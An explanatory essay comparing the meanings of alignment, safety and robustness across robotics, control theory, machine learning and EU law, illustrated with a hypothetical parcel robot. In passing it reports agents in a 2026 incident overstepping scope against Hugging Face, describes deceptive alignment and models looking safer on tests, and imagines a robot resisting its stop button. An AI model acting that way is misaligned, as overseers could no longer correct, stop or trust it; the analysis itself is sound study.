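A **vision-language-action model** turns camera pictures and a written instruction into robot movements. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present *SafeVLA* as the first systematic exploration of "safety alignment" for such models. Their introduction mentions alignment with human values, but they define safety alignment formally using the constrained Markov decision process of safe reinforcement learning, so an aligned model carries out instructions while keeping its expected costs within limits.

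Zhang and colleagues charge the robot for five kinds of unsafe behaviour:

- getting stuck or repeatedly colliding in narrow corners
- hitting an obstacle that it saw earlier but can no longer see
- damaging fragile things near the object it is handling
- knocking down something precarious, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

The models were trained and tested in simulated homes, where each rule violation at a single step added 1 to the cost. Across three kinds of task, the aligned model's total cost was about 84 percent lower than that of the best earlier method, and it completed slightly more tasks. On the hardest task, finding an object in another room and picking it up, its cost fell from 43.4 to 8.1, so the aligned robot still broke its rules, though much less often.

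Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object that a limit on expected cost allows occasional critical violations and can also make the robot too cautious. Their "safety-aligned fine-tuning" relies on the control theorist's safe set. During training, a second network, the critic, estimates the smallest safety margin the robot would have from then on if it acted as safely as possible. Training improves only task performance when this estimate is high enough, and otherwise only pushes the robot towards safer actions. Across five test environments, this method reduced total safety cost by an average of 57 percent compared with SafeVLA. Tayal and Nambi report these as measured results and claim no guarantee, because the critic's estimates can be wrong.

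In two of the environments, the critic's safety margin comes from another AI model, which answers five questions about each picture: how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading for an obstacle, whether it is touching one, how much of the obstacle is hidden, and how much room there is to manoeuvre. None concerns what the robot is trying to do. A control theorist would recognise the method as an approximation of safe control, but an AI risk researcher who had read only the title might expect a paper about the robot's goals.

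The usage has spread to classifications of the field. *SafeDojo* (2026) lists "policy-level alignment" as one of three kinds of safety mechanism for these models. The other two are improving the robot's perception and intervening while it is running.

The table gives a possible mismatch in the parcel robot for each sense that names two things to match.

| Sense | What should match | A mismatch in the parcel robot |
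|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | The system's goals and its operator's wishes | It knows which dock the operator means and prefers another |
| Value alignment | The system's conduct and human values | It films workers' breaks because the manager asked |
| Instruction following | A model's responses and its users' requests | Told to go to dock 3, it replies with a list of docks |
| Safety alignment of a robot model | The robot's behaviour and its cost limits | It keeps knocking boxes off shelves as it reaches for others |
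| Sensor alignment | Positions reported by different sensors | The camera shows a worker 17 cm from where the laser does |
| Representation alignment | Words and pictures | Told to fetch a crate, it fetches a pallet |
| Data alignment | Simulated and real data | It treats a reflection on a shiny floor as an obstacle |

### Khlaaf's argument that alignment is not safety

A company that calls its robot aligned may lead customers to think the robot is also safe. Heidy Khlaaf argues against this inference in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. The security company Trail of Bits published the paper in March 2023, but it only reached the preprint server arXiv in June 2026, so the argument is three years older than a reader who finds it there might assume. It runs as follows:

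1. Value alignment means designing AI systems so that their goals and behaviour match human values throughout their operation.
2. System requirements express what a system's makers intend or its stakeholders need.
3. Intent and needs are subjective human values, so value alignment is one kind of system requirement.
4. Safety means preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in an undesirable or harmful way. A system can cause such harm while it meets its requirements, as well as when it fails to meet them.
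5. Therefore, evidence that a system is aligned is not enough to show that it is safe.

Khlaaf illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that has to make a turn. The system requirement is that the car shall get into the appropriate lane. The safety requirement is that it shall not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 m/s².

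Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s and moves into the correct lane 8 metres ahead of another car travelling at 20 m/s. The other driver takes one second to react, which closes the gap by 5 metres. To avoid a collision in the remaining 3 metres, the driver must brake at 5²/(2 × 3), or about 4.2 m/s². The self-driving car has met its system requirement and gets its owner to the correct turning, but it has endangered the driver behind by forcing them to brake at more than twice the limit in the safety requirement.

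Khlaaf worries that developers neglect safety work because they assume a system is safe if it works as intended. She argues that even a system with well-intentioned goals needs a risk assessment. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, apply the same argument to military AI, where a system that works as intended can be especially far from safe. Even if a targeting system did exactly what its commanders wanted, the public would still need separate evidence about the danger to civilians.

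*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) lists a definition of AI safety of the kind Khlaaf criticises: the study of how to build systems aligned with human values, "in particular those of stakeholders whom the system is meant to serve". Those stakeholders do not include a visitor who wanders into the warehouse where the parcel robot works.

Dobbe and colleagues criticise this approach using the systems engineering idea that safety is an **emergent property**, which means that it arises from interactions among the parts of a system, including the people. For example, suppose two parcel robots meet in a narrow corridor and each stops to let the other pass. Neither robot has a bad goal, but together they block the corridor.

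Khlaaf's argument is weakest where it contrasts requirements with safety. By her definition, the safety rule in the lane-change example is also a system requirement, because other road users need lane changes that don't force them to brake hard. Calling alignment a requirement therefore doesn't show that it lies outside safety. It is more useful to distinguish requirements by where they come from. Engineers derive safety requirements by analyzing who could get hurt and how, and a developer who aims only to satisfy the customer may never do that analysis.

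### The reply about learned goals

AI risk researchers can also reject the third step. They often use "aligned" to mean that a system has learned the right goals, and no requirements document can determine what a system learns. Jha and colleagues note that in this tradition a system's goals "need not be identical to the intended or specified targets".

Suppose the parcel robot is required not to hinder anyone who reaches for the stop button, and its developers train it until it behaves well in every test. The trained robot might always leave the button alone, or it might do so only while a supervisor is watching. If a supervisor attended every test, the results would be the same in both cases. Khlaaf writes that the design of a machine learning model determines only how it learns, not *what* it learns.

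A robot that later hinders somebody has violated its requirements, so safety engineering already covers the failure and can classify a bad learned goal as one more cause of a hazard, like a jammed brake. But the bad goal may be harder to detect by testing. A capable system might behave well during tests in order to keep its goal, which researchers call deceptive alignment, whereas a jammed brake stays jammed when an inspector is present.

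Khlaaf and Myers West object that attributing autonomy of this kind to AI models is speculative, but their objection is harder to sustain after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, which called the attack a "misalignment incident". One agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope", then argued for continuing because the task was otherwise impossible and its peers were doing it. The incident shows that a system can produce an accurate statement of what its operators intended and then act against it, though it doesn't show that the agents had lasting goals of their own.

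Even if the reply is correct, alignment does not establish safety, and Christiano accepts this. He says that an aligned system may fail to foresee a bad side effect, and might even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. So developers who have shown that a system does what they want still have to find out who else it could hurt.

Khlaaf's stronger claim, that alignment should not be considered a subset of safety, is only partly right. Teaching a model to translate "apple" on request has little to do with safety, but checking whether a robot has learned to keep people away from its stop button means looking for a hazard.

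### Alignment, assurance and degree

Krueger also thinks that the term "alignment" misleads people. He objects that a claim such as "our AI is very aligned" conflates two questions: whether the system has the right goals, and whether anyone can tell. He calls the second question the **assurance problem** and thinks it could be much harder than the first. He writes that when companies call a model aligned, they really mean that it seems aligned to them.

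Safety engineers would recognise the problem, because a safety case is meant to supply such evidence. Testers might press the parcel robot's stop button 300 times and find that the robot never resists. If the tests are independent and resemble normal use, they can be 95 percent confident only that it resists fewer than about 1 press in 100. With 50 robots, each stopped ten times a day, that would still allow up to five failures a day. The figure means very little if the robot can tell a test from normal use.

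There is some evidence that learning about tests can affect how a model performs on them. Großmann cites an experiment in which researchers trained models further on texts describing evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety tests, which suggests that such tests can make a model look safer than it is.

Checking the model directly instead of testing it is also difficult. Großmann cites a proof that for simple neural networks, deciding whether a non-trivial alignment property holds for every possible input is NP-hard. No general method exists for deciding this for systems that can carry out any computation. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results, and that particular systems with a limited range of inputs may be much easier to check.

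Krueger also objects to talk of "solving" alignment, because AI systems "are not and have never been perfectly aligned". He thinks the question is how aligned is aligned enough, and says nobody knows the answer. SafeVLA cuts safety cost by 84 percent, which is a large improvement, but whether it is enough depends on whether the remaining violations are scraped walls or dropped knives. A functional safety engineer would set a target for each hazard before making that judgement, but there is no agreed target for how often an AI system may pursue the wrong goal.

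How much alignment people need also depends on how much they delegate. Krueger contrasts a translation app, which only has to translate when asked, with an agent that acts on its own initiative. If the app misunderstands a sentence, the user can try again. But if people give wide powers to an agent whose values differ slightly from theirs, they may not get those powers back. Research showing that a model follows instructions well is therefore weak evidence that anyone should give it such powers.

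Even perfect alignment would not settle whose intentions AI systems serve. Krueger worries that they might end up aligned with companies that care about profit rather than people, or with a small group that wants to seize power. Technical success at alignment could make both outcomes worse.

Krueger says that the confusions he lists all make the situation seem better than it is, but the word "alignment" can also make it seem worse. Großmann warns that if every harmful outcome counts as evidence of misalignment, the term becomes a catch-all explanation for failure. He imagines an AI system in the year 2000 that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By the standards of the time, the system would have been aligned. If transformers later did severe harm, someone who judged by outcomes would have to call the system misaligned, even though it had not changed.

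### Four cases with the parcel robot

Suppose the robot's language model lets it plan ahead and understand what people want, so that intent alignment applies to it. A worker asks the robot to clear some parcels out of an aisle, and it stacks them against a door without knowing that the door is a fire exit. There is a fire that night, and somebody is injured because the exit is blocked. The robot was aligned with the worker but did harm because it lacked knowledge, and better motives would not have prevented this.

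The instruction itself can also be harmful. If a manager knows that the door is a fire exit and wants the parcels there anyway, a robot that follows the manager's wishes more faithfully makes the building more dangerous. *A Real-Life Example of an Aligned System Killing Hundreds of People* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as its example. Flight software can be aligned in the loose sense of doing what its designers specified, but it doesn't "try" to do anything in Christiano's sense of the word.

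A second robot has learned to avoid being stopped and would back away from anyone who reached for its stop button. It works in a fenced aisle, and opening the gate cuts its power through a circuit it cannot affect. The robot is misaligned but harmless, and it still delivers its parcels. A functional safety engineer could reasonably accept it as long as the fence and the circuit work, whereas an AI risk researcher would want to know what happens when somebody removes them.

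Then the company removes the fence because the robot has a perfect record. A worker's sleeve catches on a parcel strap, a colleague reaches for the stop button, and the robot backs away, dragging the worker along. The robot's goals haven't changed, but it is now harmful as well as misaligned. The company had credited the robot with a record that was due to the fence.

In the last case, the robot is neither misaligned nor harmful. Asked to clear the aisle, it sees the grey door and asks for permission to block it. The worker says no, so the robot stacks the parcels elsewhere. Christiano would expect an aligned system to decide whether to ask by weighing how important the decision is against how annoying the question would be. An aligned system could still misjudge this and not ask.

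Whether harm follows depends partly on luck. On most nights there is no fire, and the first robot's parcels in front of the exit hurt nobody. Großmann compares judgements about alignment to negligence law, where courts judge an action by what was knowable at the time, regardless of the outcome. Safety engineers likewise assess risk without waiting for an injury. They would call the blocked exit unsafe even on nights without a fire, although the robot was aligned and did no harm.

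## Robustness: of what, and against which changes

A property is **robust** if it persists when circumstances change. The misaligned robot's harmlessness was not robust, because it depended on the fence staying up. Engineers and AI researchers differ over which property should persist and which changes it should survive, and they often specify neither.

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, found that "robustness" was missing from the indexes of three standard machine learning textbooks, although the field uses the word constantly. They propose that a claim of robustness has four parts:

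- a **target**, which is supposed to stay stable
- a **modifier**, which changes
- a **domain**, the range of changes that count
- a **tolerance**, the amount by which the target may move

The target is robust if no change in the domain moves it by more than the tolerance. With *T* for the target's usual value and *T*(*m*) for its value after someone sets the modifier to *m*, the condition is

distance( T, T(m) ) ≤ tolerance, for every m in the domain

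The right tolerance depends on how the model is used. A model that helps doctors make decisions needs a smaller tolerance than a filter that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

The condition must hold for every *m* in the domain, so a single bad case breaks it, however rare. It also compares the target with its own usual value, so a detector that misses half the workers in good light and half in bad light counts as robust to lighting. Freiesleben and Grote accept this, and say that robustness is the least of a model's problems if it already predicts badly under ordinary conditions.

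Robustness can even be a defect. Some methods map the parts of a picture that influenced a model's decision. Freiesleben and Grote cite research in which such maps were robust to changes in the model itself. A map that looks much the same for different models explains little about any of them.

### One controller for a family of machines

In control theory, robustness is usually defined over a family of models. IEEE's overview *Robust stability* calls a control system robustly stable if it remains stable for every machine in a stated set. In *A condition for robust stabilizability*, Kwakernaak (1982) calls a family of machines robustly stabilizable if a single controller stabilizes every machine in it.

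A small example shows what this requires:

dx/dt = ax + u

Here *x* is an error that the controller should bring to zero, such as the angle at which a two-wheeled vehicle leans. The number *a* determines how fast the lean grows if nobody corrects it, and *u* is the correction. A designer who believes that *a* is 1 might choose *u* = −1.5*x*, which gives

dx/dt = (a − 1.5)x

If *a* is 1, the right-hand side is −0.5*x*, and after four seconds the lean has shrunk to about 14 percent of its starting value. If *a* is 2, the right-hand side is +0.5*x*, and the lean grows more than sevenfold in the same time. The controller is stable for every *a* below 1.5, so it is robust for values from 0.5 to 1.4, but not for values from 1 to 2.

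The designer could cover the second range with *u* = −3*x*. This doubles the correction for a given lean, and also the needless correction when the sensor reports a lean that isn't there.

For some families, no controller of this kind works. If the motor might be wired backwards, the correction enters the equation as either +*u* or −*u*. With *a* = 1 and *u* = −*kx*, stability requires *k* to be greater than 1 for the correct wiring and less than −1 for the reversed wiring. Kwakernaak proved that, for each family in a broad class, a single controller works for every member. For machines with one input and one output, one of his conditions is that a number like the coefficient of *u* here keeps the same sign throughout the family.

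### Optimal controllers without a guaranteed margin

An optimal controller is the best one for its designer's model, but it may fail on a machine that differs only slightly from that model. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed this for LQG control, a method that *(Robust) Control Theory Fundamentals* (Parrilo, 2019) describes as state of the art.

The method, called linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, minimizes a combination of squared errors and squared effort, assuming a linear model and random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. Because the controller cannot measure the machine's whole state, it estimates the state from noisy measurements and acts on the estimate. A **gain margin** is the range of factors by which the machine's response to commands can differ from the model without making the system unstable. Control theorists already knew that the optimal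 controller has guaranteed margins if it can measure the whole state exactly. Doyle's paper, whose abstract reads in full "There are none," showed that no margins are guaranteed when the controller has to rely on an estimate.

He proved it with one example. Let *m* be the machine's real response divided by the response in the model, so that *m* = 1 if the model is right. Stability then requires

m < 1 + 1/(df)

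with *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*) and *d* = 2 + √(4 + *σ*). The designer chooses *q*, the weight on errors compared with effort, and *σ* is the strength of the noise that disturbs the machine. If both are 1, the product *df* is about 18, and a machine that responds 6 percent more strongly than the model is unstable. If both are 10,000, an excess of about a hundredth of a percent is enough. Larger values shrink the margin further, without limit. Instability also sets in when the response is slightly too weak.

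In Doyle's example with *q* = 1, a controller that measures the whole state stays stable as long as the system's response is at least about 47 percent of the expected value, with no upper limit, according to an informal university note, *doyle counterexample*. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) uses a discrete-time version of the example, in which the system stays stable only if the response is no more than 0.07 percent stronger or 2 percent weaker than expected.

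Doyle concluded that designers have to check the margin of each LQG design, since the method does not guarantee one. He did not show that every LQG controller is fragile. He also noted that the margins deteriorate as control effort is given less weight in the cost function or as the noise gets larger. Engineers had often treated both adjustments as improvised ways to improve sensitivity. Parrilo tells his students that optimality does not guarantee robustness and may harm it.

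Learning from data does not remove the difficulty. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, proved a lower limit on how far a controller learned from recorded data must fall short of the optimal one near a given machine. The limit applies to any learning algorithm that produces a stabilizing linear controller. It depends on two quantities:

- how steeply the cost rises when the learner gets the machine's parameters slightly wrong
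- how much the recorded data reveal about those parameters

In classic fragile examples, including one inspired by Doyle's, the limit is high unless the learner has a lot of data. Giving the learner a longer history of observations, a common remedy in reinforcement learning, does not remove this limit. The theorem covers only linear machines and data recorded beforehand, so it does not show how a large neural network on a warehouse robot would perform.

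Lee and colleagues recommend running experiments to measure the parameters the task depends on, and designing machines that are easier to control. For the parcel robot, a few dozen emergency stops on wet concrete could help more than thousands of extra deliveries on a dry floor, and better tyres could help more than either.

### The parcel robot on a wet floor

Put the parcel robot 1.5 metres from a worker and let it move at 2 m/s. On the dry floor that its stopping-distance rule assumes, the distance left after an emergency stop is

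h = 1.5 − 2²/(2 × 2) = +0.5 m

On the wet floor, where the brakes deliver only 1 m/s², it is

h = 1.5 − 2²/(2 × 1) = −0.5 m

No command can now prevent contact. Even if the robot brakes as hard as it can, it reaches the worker at √(2² − 2 × 1 × 1.5) = 1 m/s, half its original speed.

In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the target is the absence of contact and the tolerance is zero. The modifier is the braking strength, and the domain contains only one value, 2 m/s². A designer can widen the domain to the range from 1 to 2 m/s². The stopping distance is longest when the brakes are weakest, so the designer only has to check 1 m/s², at which the robot needs 2 metres to stop from full speed.

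The rule for both floors slows the robot even on dry days. In an aisle so cluttered that the robot can never see more than 1 metre ahead, the dry-floor rule lets it travel at 2 m/s, but the rule for both floors allows only √2, or about 1.4 m/s, so a 100-metre aisle takes 71 seconds instead of 50. In *Machine learning in the wild*, an interview by David Beyer, the computer scientist Benjamin Recht calls robustness and performance competing objectives.

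The company can recover some of the speed. If the robot measures how wet the floor is, it can slow down only when necessary, but its safety then depends on the moisture sensor as well as the brakes. Or the company can exclude wet floors from the operational design domain, the conditions under which the robot is designed to function, and send someone to close the aisle whenever there is a spill. Neither approach covers a patch of oil on which the brakes slow the robot at 0.5 m/s² and it needs 4 metres to stop.

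### Random changes and chosen changes to a picture

Recht says that control theorists prepare for the worst case within a set of disturbances, while machine learning researchers almost always treat errors as random. He illustrates the difference with twenty numbers, each either +1 or −1. In the worst case their sum is 20. If coin flips determine the signs, the sum is typically about 5 in absolute value, and the chance of getting 20 is about one in a million.

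The difference grows with the number of inputs, and a picture has a great many. Imagine a simple detector that multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports a person if the total is above zero. A picture of a worker scores 0.6. Camera noise now changes every pixel by 0.01, up or down at random, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by

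0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01

An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that every one lowers the total, which then moves by

0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1

The score falls to −0.4 and the detector no longer reports the worker, although no pixel has changed by more than it did in the noisy picture.

Researchers fooled real detectors with small, carefully chosen changes more than a decade ago. Machine learning researchers call resistance to such changes **adversarial robustness**. Freiesleben and Grote summarise what was known by 2023. Attackers could often succeed without seeing inside a model, because a change that fooled one model tended to fool others. A coloured patch in a scene had disrupted software that self-driving cars use to perceive motion. Defences usually worked only against certain attacks, and some researchers suspected that the defences made models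 less accurate on ordinary pictures.

The dominant explanation at the time, according to Freiesleben and Grote, was that models learn every pattern that helps predict the answer, including patterns people cannot perceive. An attacker alters these imperceptible patterns without changing how the picture looks to a person. The detector in the example relies on thousands of such faint clues.

### Distribution shift

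Most changes that a robot meets are not caused by an attacker. Distribution shift, the difference between training data and the data a model receives in use, can have a cause as ordinary as a broken lamp. Freiesleben and Grote cite a model that matched certified eye specialists at grading diabetic eye disease. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because nurses and technicians had to take them in poor light.

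Shift can also alter what the data mean. A dry cough and a loss of smell were clear signs of COVID-19 in 2020, but were less typical of the variants circulating by the end of 2022. A model trained on the older records would give too much weight to those symptoms, even if every patient described them accurately. In the warehouse, a detector may have learned that a yellow vest means a person. If staff start hanging yellow vests on shelves that need repair, the robot will stop for those shelves, even though the camera still works and the vests look the same.

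A system can cause the shift itself. If the parcel robot always gives way early, workers may learn to step out closer in front of it, and the distances in its training data will no longer match those in the aisle. Developers can retrain the robot on the new behaviour, but people may then adapt again.

The domain is harder to state here than in control theory. "Every braking strength from 1 to 2 m/s²" is an exact set, but nobody can list every way one warehouse may differ from another. Developers usually collect data from a few different places and measure how much performance falls. Freiesleben and Grote add that a domain containing every possible shift makes little sense, because every model's performance drops under some conditions.

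### Prompts that get round a model's rules

Developers of language models also call a model robust if it keeps following its rules when users try to get it to break them. The target, which should stay stable, is the refusal of certain requests, and the modifier, which varies, is their wording. The change in wording need not be small. A user may rewrite a forbidden request completely, surround it with an invented story or spread it over a long conversation. The purpose of the request stays the same, but a program cannot measure purpose the way it can measure a change in brightness.

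Someone trying to get past a model's refusals often needs to succeed only once, and the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts, just as the chance of a failure grows with the number of steps in a delivery. A model that refuses 99.9 percent of prompts will probably comply at least once if someone makes 1,000 independent attempts.

Adversarial prompts can have aims other than getting a forbidden answer. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) mentions a test for models that answer medical questions, in which testers add misleading details about the patient and check whether the answer changes. A model could ignore the details and still give in to a user who wants it to break its rules, or the reverse, so its score on this test does not predict how well it resists such users.

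### Skills that carry over and goals that do not

AI risk researchers are also interested in the goal that a trained system pursues, which none of these tests measures. They distinguish this goal from the system's capabilities because one may carry over to a new setting without the other. When the capabilities carry over but the intended goal does not, they call the failure **goal misgeneralization**.

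Suppose a blue sign hung over every dock in the warehouse where the parcel robot was trained. Heading for the dock and heading for the blue sign would have earned the same reward, so training did not favour either policy. If the company then moves to a building where a blue sign hangs over the canteen, a robot that learned to head for the sign may take parcels there.

If the robot's skills do not carry over, it gets stuck among unfamiliar shelves and somebody fetches it. If its skills and the intended goal both carry over, it delivers the parcels. If only its skills carry over, it plans an efficient route, avoids people and slows down for wet patches, but stacks the parcels in the canteen doorway instead of delivering them.

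A control engineer could correctly certify this last robot as robust, because it avoids people on every floor in the stated family and is stable under every load. The certification covers clearance and stability but not where the robot goes. An engineer asked to check deliveries to the dock would have found the fault, but only in a building where the dock and the blue sign were in different places.

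Robust control can make a wrong goal harder to correct. Suppose a worker shoves a robot to keep it out of the canteen. A controller designed to hold the robot's route against disturbances treats the shove like a bump in the floor and steers back, without any model of what the worker wants.

The cause is similar to what machine learning researchers call **shortcut learning**. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that detects COVID-19 in X-rays but relies on clinicians' handwritten notes, which are absent when the model is in use. In both cases, an unintended rule fits the training data as well as the intended one. The classifier then gives individual wrong answers, whereas the robot carries out a series of well-chosen actions that lead to the wrong place.

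For a simple carrier that drives towards whatever is blue, it is enough to say that the robot has learned to respond to the wrong feature. The word "goal" becomes more useful if the robot finds new means to the same end. If someone closes the aisle to the canteen and the robot goes round by the loading bay to reach the blue sign, an observer can predict the detour from the robot's goal but not from its usual route alone.

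AI risk researchers tend to consider a system that competently pursues the wrong goal worse than one that has lost skill generally, because an incompetent system rarely achieves much. That is not always true of small machines, since a robot that has become bad at detecting people may injure more of them than one that skilfully delivers to the wrong place. The argument is stronger for systems with wide powers, which could do great damage by pursuing the wrong goal.

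Developers can reduce the problem by varying the training, for instance by putting red signs over some docks and blue signs elsewhere. But this only breaks the correlation between the dock and the features they thought to vary.

### Definitions in standards and law

International standards also define robustness, but their definitions differ. *Robustness (glossary)*, an entry in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, quotes a 2010 ISO/IEC/IEEE definition of robustness as the degree to which a system "can function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions." This definition requires correct functioning under two kinds of change, but does not specify how invalid the inputs or how stressful the conditions may be.

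The newer standards for AI no longer specify which kinds of change a system must be robust against. ISO/IEC 22989, the general vocabulary for AI, lists robustness, reliability and resilience among its terms for trustworthiness, according to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Information technology*. Tamponi and colleagues report that ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a related technical report on neural networks, describes robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. The software quality site arc42 quotes a similar definition from ISO/IEC 25059, with "functional correctness" in place of "performance".

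No parcel robot could literally satisfy a definition that covers "any circumstances". For example, a robot could not stop on a floor without friction. Engineers who apply the definition therefore have to choose which circumstances to include, and two companies may choose differently.

"Performance" is also ambiguous. As arc42 explains, it typically refers to speed and efficiency in software engineering, and in AI to how well a system does its task. To show that a detector maintains its performance, a software engineer might send it a large number of images and measure the delay, whereas a machine learning researcher would count the workers it fails to detect.

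Nolte, Rateike and Finck point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that the Act does not define robustness. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Article 15(4) requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Article 15(5) covers attempts by outsiders to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

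In Nolte and colleagues' reading, the EU AI Act treats accidental problems as a matter of robustness and deliberate ones as a matter of cybersecurity. A recital quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) supports this reading, because it connects cybersecurity with "malicious third parties".

The Act uses "robustness" differently from machine learning researchers. If recruitment software, which the Act can class as high-risk, misreads a CV because the scan is crooked, the Act's robustness rule applies. If an applicant hides text in a CV to trick the software into ranking it first, the cybersecurity rule probably applies. A machine learning researcher would call both robustness problems, the crooked scan natural and the hidden text adversarial.

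Legal writers do not all follow the division either. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes robustness under Article 15 as a system's ability to keep operating as intended when people deliberately try to subvert its safeguards. A footnote limits the passage to adversarial robustness and notes that accidental robustness comes up elsewhere. A reader who missed the footnote could take robustness to mean nearly the opposite of what Nolte and colleagues mean by it.

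The standards and the Act therefore differ partly in strictness. No system can meet the standards' requirement of "any circumstances", while the Act's "appropriate" level could mean almost anything until someone defines it. Neither phrase specifies which changes a developer has to test or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) tries to turn Article 15 into checks, such as exposing a system to extreme loads, monitoring its data for drift, and deliberately breaking parts of it under realistic conditions. These tests are sensible, but an assessor would still need to know what result counts as a pass.

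Tamponi and colleagues doubted in November 2025 that the planned European standards would provide one. The work on robustness dealt almost exclusively with neural networks, and treated them all alike. They also saw a conflict in a report by the European Commission's research centre, which asked for a small number of standards that apply across sectors yet are clear and prescriptive enough for particular uses. They proposed common principles at the top, with lists of relevant changes for each domain below them, and a public collection of tests that developers can add to.

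They acknowledge that general standards are more efficient to develop and maintain. A company that sells the same camera software to hospitals, farms and warehouses would also rather meet one standard than three. But lighting in an operating theatre and dust in a barn are different problems, and a buyer can infer little about how the software handles one from a test of how it handles the other.

### Which claims can be compared

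The table gives the four parts of a robustness claim, where people usually state them, for each sense illustrated with the parcel robot. The robot here includes the added language model.

| Sense of "robust" | What should stay stable | Under which changes | How much may it move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust control | No contact with people | Any braking strength from 1 to 2 m/s² | Not at all |
| Adversarial robustness | The detector's answer | Any change of up to 0.01 in each pixel | Not at all |
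| Robustness to distribution shift | The detector's accuracy | Pictures from a second warehouse | By a few percentage points on average |
| Resistance to prompts | Refusal of forbidden requests | The attempts that testers make | By a stated share of attempts |
| Robustness of goals | What the robot tries to bring about | A new building | No agreed measure |
| Article 15 | Consistent performance | Errors, faults and inconsistencies | By an "appropriate" amount |

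Robustness claims from different rows cannot be ranked against each other. A robot with a robust braking rule cannot be called more or less robust than one whose detector withstands small changes to its images, and a careful buyer would want both properties.

Even within a row, calling two rules robust is not enough to rank them. If two braking rules both rule out contact, and one covers decelerations of 1 to 2 m/s² while the other covers 1.5 to 2 m/s², the first is more robust because its range contains the other's. If one rule covers wet floors but only light loads, and the other covers heavy loads but only dry floors, neither range contains the other, so the ranking depends on which conditions occur in the warehouse.

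Comparisons of robustness should also consider the starting level of performance. Suppose one detector finds 98 percent of workers in good light and 90 percent in bad light, while another finds 80 percent and 78 percent. Judged by the drop alone, the second is more robust, because it loses 2 percentage points rather than 8. But it misses more workers in both conditions, so a developer who advertises the drop should also report the detection rates in good and bad light.

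Evidence for the same robustness claim can differ in strength. A proof that no change of up to 0.01 per pixel alters a model's answer is stronger than a test in which attacks of that size failed, because the test covers only the attacks tried. Tamponi and colleagues note that testing with weak attacks can lead developers to overestimate a model's robustness.

Two medical studies use neural networks to detect disease in images and report the same measure of accuracy before and after a change, but the changes differ. In the kidney cancer study, the change consists of six kinds of attack on tissue slides. In the tuberculosis study, the network learned from chest X-rays taken at a hospital in Shenzhen and was then tested on X-rays from the United States. Even if the tuberculosis network lost less accuracy, that would not show that it was the more robust of the two, because the study did not test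 it against attacks.

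## Exploration and reward hacking

A braking rule that covers decelerations from 1 to 2 m/s² only protects people if the deceleration the floor's grip allows is within that range. Someone has to check this, usually by having the robot try an action whose outcome is unknown. Roboticists and reinforcement learning researchers call this exploration, while control engineers more often call it probing or exciting the system. These groups all do it to collect information, but about different things.

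### Exploring the building, the machine and the reward

In robotic mapping, exploration means covering unknown space. The robot divides the floor plan into small squares, marks each as free, occupied or unknown, and drives to a place where free squares border unknown ones. It finishes when it cannot reach any more of these borders. The parcel robot could map the whole warehouse this way and learn nothing about grip, because a laser scanner measures the distance to the shelves, not how slippery the floor is.

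A control engineer explores the machine. Suppose the robot's speed *v* changes according to

dv/dt = bu − cv

where *u* is the command to the motor, *b* is how strongly the motor responds and *c* is the drag. The engineer records the robot cruising at a steady 2 m/s with a command of 1. The speed isn't changing, so *b* = 2*c*, and an hour of cruising only repeats that equation. A motor response of 0.4 with a drag of 0.2 fits the data, but so does 4 with 2. A single start from rest settles the matter. At zero speed there is no drag, so if the robot accelerates at 0.4 m/s², *b* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.2.

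**Persistent excitation** is the requirement that the commands keep varying enough for recent data to determine every unknown. For this robot, it means that over every stretch of some fixed length the quantity

(Σu²)(Σv²) − (Σuv)²

stays above a fixed positive number. Two measurements at *u* = 1 and *v* = 2 give 2 × 8 − 4² = 0, so they fail. If one of them comes from a start at rest, the result is 2 × 4 − 2² = 4. The excitation has to be persistent because the machine and its surroundings change, and Monday's data do not cover the puddle that forms on Tuesday.

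Grip is harder to learn than drag because the amount of grip affects the robot's motion only once the robot starts to slip. A robot that never brakes harder than 0.5 m/s² stops in the same distance on the wet floor as on the dry one. To tell the floors apart, it has to try to brake harder than the wet floor allows.

Such a test takes time away from deliveries. In **dual control**, the controller chooses each command both for its effect on the task and for the information it yields. In the section on robustness, the robot could cross the cluttered aisle in 50 seconds if it knew the floor was dry and in 71 seconds if it had to allow for a wet one. If a test stop at the entrance takes 3 seconds and the floor is dry with probability *p*, the test saves 21*p* − 3 seconds on average, so it is worth making when *p* is more than one in seven. (The test can't detect a puddle halfway along, so this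 only works if the whole aisle has the same grip.) For most realistic machines, the best trade-off is too hard to calculate exactly, so engineers often add small test signals to an ordinary controller instead.

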